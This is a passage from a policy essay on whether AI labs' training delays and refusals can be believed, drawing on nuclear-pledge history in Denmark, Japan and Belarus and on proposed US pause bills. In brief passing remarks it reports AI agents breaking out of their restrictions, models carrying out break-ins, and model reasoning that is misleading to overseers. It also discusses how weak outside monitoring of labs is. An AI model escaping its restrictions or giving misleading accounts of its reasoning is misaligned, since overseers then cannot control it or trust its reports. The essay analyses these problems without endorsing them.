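They consider inspections almost impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief and a fraudulent email, which leaves an inspector nothing to count. This is a good objection to a rule about uses, but a weaker one to a limit on very large training runs, which need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. Their point about China's lag can also support the case for delay, since a country that is short of chips and six months or more behind is less able to exploit a six-week American delay.

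The strongest part of their case is the difference in enforcement. An American company that broke a federal limit would face prosecution, and its employees might report the violation. Chinese developers would answer to a government that has its own reasons to ignore violations.

### The American bills

The most far-reaching proposals in Congress come from the left. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat, announced a bill to halt construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a wide range of other AI laws. Sanders said the freeze would give the country time to work out how to make AI safe and effective. Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who suggested renaming the bill the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act".

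Sanders and Representative Greg Casar later introduced bills to restrict the models, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the bills would halt work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until the government had a process for reviewing their safety. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that threshold, so the halt would cover practically every new frontier model.

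After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause, a cabinet-level department for AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The pause would end once the review process was in place, but lifting the ban would take a new law. The sponsors' proposed law would bind all American firms at once, which addresses the problem of one firm replacing another that holds back. It would not bind firms elsewhere, and Landes lists the lack of a parallel international agreement among the main obstacles.

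Both bills are still in committee. Their supporters would also have to define superintelligence precisely enough to send people to prison for building it, and President Trump opposes restrictions of this kind.

### Whether anyone has slowed in response

By early December 2026, only days after Amodei's essay, no rival had publicly announced a matching delay. OpenAI had stopped some training in August and again in September, but it did so because its own agents had broken out of their restrictions. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, after Amodei's first call for a slowdown.

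Rivals have copied less demanding measures. Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit independent evaluators, and by early December OpenAI had announced that it was allowing them in at least some form, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. OpenAI then went further than Anthropic by publishing its perplexity scores, and Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to do the same.

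This pattern partly supports Amodei's idea of a race to the top. Companies have followed each other in becoming more open, which requires them to give up relatively little, but not in slowing down. Even their openness is hard to credit to example alone, since the attack on Hugging Face had put every developer under pressure from the public and Congress.

Anthropic seems to have changed its mind about waiting for others. In June it said it would bring governments, researchers and rival companies together to work out whether a coordinated slowdown was feasible, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*. Tech Trenches described the company's pledge as applying only if every rival slowed too, and predicted that Anthropic would never have to keep it. The November delay is much smaller than the slowdown Anthropic discussed in June, but it does not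 depend on rivals slowing too, and the company has begun it without waiting for anyone else to agree.

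## Can others believe the refusal, and does it last?

Anthropic's delay reduces the risk from its next model even if nobody believes the company is delaying. It would reassure a rival government only if that government believed it, and outsiders have little way to check that the company isn't already training the model. A refusal made to avoid causing harm works as long as it is kept, but one made to avoid attack has to be believed. An enemy that suspects a lie may attack a government that has kept its promise, and a government that secretly breaks its promise may stay as safe as an honest one for as long as its enemy is fooled.

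The enemy doesn't need to be certain either way. Patell and Guest model a state that is about to acquire AI powerful enough to dominate a rival, which must decide whether to attack first. Let $c$ be the cost of that war to the rival, $V_B$ its loss if the other state dominates it, and $x$ the chance it sees of that happening. Waiting costs the rival $xV_B$ on average, so their payoffs imply that it should attack when

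$$x > \frac{c}{V_B}$$

If a rival would lose 10 from a war and 40 from being dominated, it attacks when it puts the chance of domination above 25%. Evidence that lowers its estimate from 30% to 20% therefore prevents the war, but a drop from 90% to 50% does not.

A government or company can fail to give that assurance by secretly breaking its refusal, keeping it without being able to prove it, or openly withdrawing it.

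### Denmark's exception in Greenland

In December 1957 the Danish prime minister, H. C. Hansen, told NATO that Denmark would not accept nuclear weapons. A month earlier he had privately let the United States bring them into Greenland, which was Danish territory. The US Air Force had a base at Thule under a 1951 defence agreement. On 13 November the American ambassador, Val Peterson, had asked Hansen whether he wanted to be told if the United States stored nuclear weapons at the base.

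Hansen's written answer, dated 16 November, is printed in danmarkshistorien.dk's *H.C. Hansen-notatet til USA's ambassadør Val Peterson, 16. november 1957*. He called the weapons "munition of a special kind". He noted that Peterson had presented no concrete plan and had not asked what the Danish government thought, and concluded that the remarks did not "give rise to any comments from my side". He told neither his government nor parliament's foreign policy committee.

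Hansen handed the note over on 18 November, allowed one copy for each side and insisted on no publicity then or later, according to the U.S. State Department's 1968 *Informal Record of Remarks*. Washington treated his silence as permission. The National Security Archive, an American institute that publishes declassified documents, calls it a "green light".

Four bombs and 15 non-nuclear bomb components arrived at Thule in February 1958 and left about eight months later. The nuclear researcher Hans Kristensen reports in *U.S. Letter to the Danish Government* that the base held 48 air-defence weapons from December 1959 until the summer of 1965. His longer account, *Denmark's Thulegate* (2004), estimates that bombers armed with nuclear weapons also flew over Greenland almost daily from July 1961 to January 1968. Danish officials could not have found the weapons by searching cargo because, as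 Hansen noted, the 1951 agreement let American supplies into Greenland without inspection.

Some Danish officials knew, or could have guessed, that the United States was bringing nuclear weapons to Greenland. In 1964, after a bomber carrying two nuclear weapons crashed in Maryland, the American ambassador discussed with the official responsible for Greenland what Denmark could say if the same thing happened near the Thule base. In *No nuclear arms on Danish soil, or what?* (2022), the peace campaigner Tom Vilmer Paamand goes further, writing that successive prime ministers were kept informed about the weapons at the base.

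On 21 January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire over Greenland and crashed onto the sea ice about 12 kilometres from Thule, killing one of its seven crew. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered radioactive debris, but there was no nuclear explosion. The next day Denmark's prime minister, Jens Otto Krag, and its foreign minister announced that the country's nuclear policy covered Greenland and its airspace, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the crash. American officials had understood the policy very differently. A month later Denmark's chief of defence told the American embassy that Danish officials had always taken Hansen's refusal to apply only to the European part of the country.

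Denmark then asked for an absolute ban. The U.S. State Department's *Briefing Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs (Leddy)* describes the secret settlement the two governments reached in May. The United States promised not to store nuclear weapons in Greenland, or fly them over it, without Danish consent, but it told the Danes orally that it might fly first and consult later if a grave threat arose suddenly. In its public statement, which the State Department reprints, the Danish government announced that nuclear arms "may not be stocked in Greenland" and that international law now guaranteed this. The statement did not mention the possibility of consent or the emergency exception.

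Hansen's note became public only in 1995. A government report that June blamed him for giving the Americans a tacit go-ahead. The foreign minister, Niels Helveg Petersen, then assured the press that although armed bombers had flown over Greenland, no nuclear weapons had ever been on the ground. A few days later the American government informed him by letter that nuclear weapons had been on the ground there.

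The secret probably did little to raise the danger from Moscow, which had reason to strike a large American air base with a missile-warning radar anyway. But people living near Thule bore a risk of accident that Danish voters thought their government had refused. Under the source argument, Denmark's refusal had failed by February 1958, regardless of who knew about it.

### Japan's undefined word

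When Japan and the United States revised their security treaty in 1960, Washington agreed to consult Tokyo before the "introduction" of nuclear weapons into Japan. An unpublished record of the negotiations added that this would not affect existing procedures for the "entry" of American ships and aircraft. The Americans considered a port call by a warship carrying nuclear weapons to be entry, which did not require consultation. The Japanese government told parliament that such a visit would require it.

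In 1963 the American ambassador, Edwin Reischauer, explained to the foreign minister, Masayoshi Ohira, how Washington defined the "introduction" of nuclear weapons. Japan did not protest or change what it told parliament. Because Washington never asked to consult, Japanese ministers could say that no nuclear weapons had entered the country. American officials repeated that they had always honoured their treaty obligations, as the National Security Archive recounts, and under their own definition this was true.

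A new Japanese government ordered an inquiry in 2009. *Panel confirms Japan-U.S. secret pacts, leads to gov’t policy shift* (Tanaka, 2010) reports that the expert panel concluded the Japanese and U.S. governments had deliberately left the question open in 1960, so that nuclear-armed ships could call at Japanese ports, Japan could deny it and neither side would complain. The panel called this a tacit agreement and described the Japanese government's explanations as dishonest, "including lies". Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada said he could no longer state that nuclear weapons had not been brought in.

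The foreign ministry also searched 4,423 of its own files in an internal inquiry. It found copies of the unpublished record but concluded that the two governments had understood it differently. That may be true of 1960, but after 1963 Tokyo knew how Washington read the record and said nothing. A note Okada prepared in 2022 shows that the Japanese government still counts port calls as introduction. The exception it considered in 2026 would therefore have openly permitted what earlier governments had allowed while denying it.

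### Neither confirm nor deny

Both secrets were easier to keep because the United States will neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship, aircraft or base has nuclear weapons. After the Thule crash it told Denmark that this policy applied "anywhere in the world". The policy works only if officials never make an exception. If the navy said that one destroyer carried no nuclear weapons, its silence about the next would suggest that the second ship did carry them. As long as officials keep to the policy, an enemy has to treat every ship that could carry the weapons as if it did.

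This makes a port ban hard to enforce and also weakens the protection it offers. A Soviet planner who saw an American warship in Yokosuka harbour had to assume that it might be nuclear-armed, whatever the Japanese government had promised its voters. Even if the United States had respected the ban, the planner could not have known. New Zealand's prime minister judges each ship from other information, which can keep a promise to New Zealanders but gives an enemy very little evidence.

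The United States made port bans more believable than host governments had been able to when it took tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines in 1991. The announcement covered whole classes of vessel, so nobody had to ask about each ship. Okada relied on it in 2010 when he said that visiting ships no longer brought nuclear weapons into Japan. The new American sea-launched nuclear cruise missile would remove that reassurance.

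American officials kept to the rule even when they admitted the facts. In a 1995 letter to Denmark, they warned that if anyone published it, Washington would "neither confirm nor deny its validity".

### Refusals withdrawn in the open

Some governments and companies drop a refusal publicly. The table gives three recent examples.

| Who | Earlier commitment | What replaced it | Reason offered |
|---|---|---|---|
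| Belarus | The constitution set the goal of making the country a "nuclear-free zone" and a neutral state | From 2022, a clause excluding military aggression against other states from Belarusian territory | President Alexander Lukashenko had said he would invite Russian nuclear weapons if American ones moved to Poland |
| Google | From 2018, no weapons whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | From February 2025, human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | Global competition over AI, which Google said democracies should lead |
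| Anthropic | From 2023, a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of models it could not make safe enough | From February 2026, no pause if the company lacks a significant lead over a competitor | Stopping alone while less careful developers carried on would not make the world safer |

Belarusians voted on the constitutional change on 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarusian territory. In 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that the first Russian warheads had arrived in Belarus. *Bombs away* (Kütt, Podvig and Mian, 2023) cites the United Nations' view that this was the first new agreement to host nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Belarusian crews had trained to fly with the Russian weapons, and Lukashenko offered "nuclear weapons for everyone" who joined his union with Russia.

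A constitutional clause is usually harder to drop than a minister's statement, but only if someone can stop the government from changing it. Lukashenko controlled the referendum that removed Belarus's clause, and Western governments dismissed the result. The clause was also weakly worded, since it stated an aim and prohibited nothing. Lithuania's ban is safer because its parliament could refuse to amend it.

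Google had adopted its pledge after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Anthropic's promise to pause had been a central part of its safety policy. Lukashenko, Google and Anthropic all justified their changes by pointing to what others were doing or might do. Only Anthropic's original commitment had allowed for this, and only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Self-interest also explains the changes, since Lukashenko depended on Moscow and the two companies had customers to win. A rival could hardly have predicted from the original promises which pressures would break them.

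Under its newer wording, Anthropic promises less but ties any pause to its lead. In principle this lets outsiders predict when it will hold back, but the company judges its own lead. Anthropic has also shown more restraint than its policy requires. Two days after the change took effect, Amodei refused the Defense Department's terms, and in November he delayed pretraining even though the company had dropped its broader pledge to pause. A company can keep holding back after dropping a promise, but outsiders then have less to hold it to.

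Even a refusal still in force may cover less than people suppose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids countries such as Germany and Belgium to receive control of nuclear weapons, but Kütt and colleagues quote the United States telling its NATO allies during the negotiations that after a decision to go to war "the treaty would no longer be controlling". They also class Spain with Denmark and Norway as barring nuclear weapons only in peacetime, though the terms Spanish voters approved in 1986 contain no such limit. If specialists in nuclear hosting read Spain's rule that way, Russian military planners may too.

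### Making a promise expensive to break

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They group the losses a government could accept by when they occur and whether they depend on what it does later.

- Tying hands means accepting a cost that falls due only if the government breaks its word, such as public disgrace.
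- A sunk cost is one it pays now, whatever it does later.
- An instalment cost is one it will pay in future, whatever it does. A state that builds a military base abroad has a sunk cost in the construction and an instalment cost in the upkeep.
- A reducible cost is one it pays now and can recover later by behaving as promised, much as a tenant recovers a deposit.

Sunk costs are the least useful here. Suppose the state building the AI would lose 10 units in a preventive war and gain 100 by dominating its rival. A government with no wish to dominate would spend up to 10 to avoid the war. A government that secretly meant to dominate would spend up to 110, because it would avoid the war and gain the 100. The dishonest government would spend anything the honest one would, so the spending doesn't show whether a government is honest. Instalment costs have the same flaw. A penalty for breaking the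 promise can deter the dishonest government, but only if the penalty is at least as large as the 100 that government would gain.

The government also has to expect to suffer the penalty. If outsiders would detect only half of all breaches, the penalty must be at least twice the gain. Hansen risked a scandal in 1957, but it came 35 years after he died. Reputation has another weakness, since voters may not want to punish a leader who broke a promise to an enemy and profited by it.

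Two difficulties make promises about powerful AI harder to believe than promises about warheads. A state that acquires such AI may become so strong that penalties which seem large today no longer matter to it. Its intentions may also change, either because new people take office or because power changes the people already there. A Danish government that let in American bombs would gain far less than dominance, so the scandal of being caught might be enough to deter it. But its intentions could change too, as they could wherever a refusal rests on ministers' statements.

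Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising options, though they admit that these are far outside normal policy. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. The host would gain importance as a guarantor, but if the United States cheated, it might attack the host to get its chips back. A simpler version might work for companies. A developer could deposit money with a regulator and lose it if it trained a model beyond an agreed limit. As with a fine, the deposit would have to be large enough to outweigh the expected gain from cheating, given the chance of not being caught.

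A government can go further and make the forbidden act impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Examples would be a weapon that could fire only after an enemy had attacked, or AI that reliably refused to help dominate other countries. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who holds the weights can cheaply remove the refusals. The AI could also help build a successor without the restriction, or invent a weapon that works without it. A developer that deletes a model's weights still knows how to train another.

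A rival can still be satisfied with less than a guarantee. It may doubt that dominance is possible, or it may expect to catch up within a few years, so that the promise only has to hold until then. In either case, several modest measures together might keep it from becoming suspicious enough to attack.

### What outsiders can see inside a firm

Patell and Guest write that to trust a rival's restraint over AI, a government would have to establish that the systems it knows about have no dangerous abilities or habits, and that the rival has no powerful systems hidden from it. The tools for checking known systems are immature, and developers would have to reveal secrets to inspectors. Ruling out hidden systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the rival's country.

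The inspectors in South Africa had an easier job. They could examine bomb parts, uranium and the plants that made it, and the government wanted them to succeed. Chips and electricity are the nearest equivalents for AI. A data centre that draws 1,000 megawatts is hard to hide, so outsiders could plausibly monitor the number and size of such sites. They would find it much harder to see what the sites are doing, since a company that stopped training could keep its chips just as busy answering customers' questions. Devices built into the chips might one day report or limit their use, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the most flexible kind could still need several years of development.

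Evaluators inside a company could answer some of these questions now. Someone with an employee's access could read the training schedule, check whether a run had stopped and talk to staff who disagreed with the official account. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit such evaluators. But a company can narrow or end the access it grants, whereas a treaty or law can give inspectors rights that the company can't withdraw.

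Outsiders currently see only part of what the leading developers do internally. They can test a released model, notice that a promised one hasn't appeared, estimate the size of a data centre and read what the company publishes. They mostly can't see how staff use unreleased models, when a training run starts or whether a pause covers everything the company implies. They have often learned of trouble by accident. Hugging Face noticed the July attack itself, and Google disclosed its models' break-ins after a newspaper had asked about them. METR reconstructed what OpenAI's agents had done, but only after the attack and with records OpenAI supplied. If the newest models' written reasoning is sometimes misleading, as employees have told reporters, even full records may not be enough.

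Restricted computers and fewer outside suppliers make a model harder to steal, but they can also make a company's restraint harder to believe, because they keep out spies who could have confirmed it. A foreign intelligence service that had penetrated Anthropic, for example, might know that the January training run hadn't started early. When the United States gave up biological weapons, Soviet officials assumed that it had hidden them, and it had no inspectors it could call in to show otherwise. An evaluator such as METR might convince Congress that a company had paused, but Chinese officials have much less reason to trust an American non-profit.
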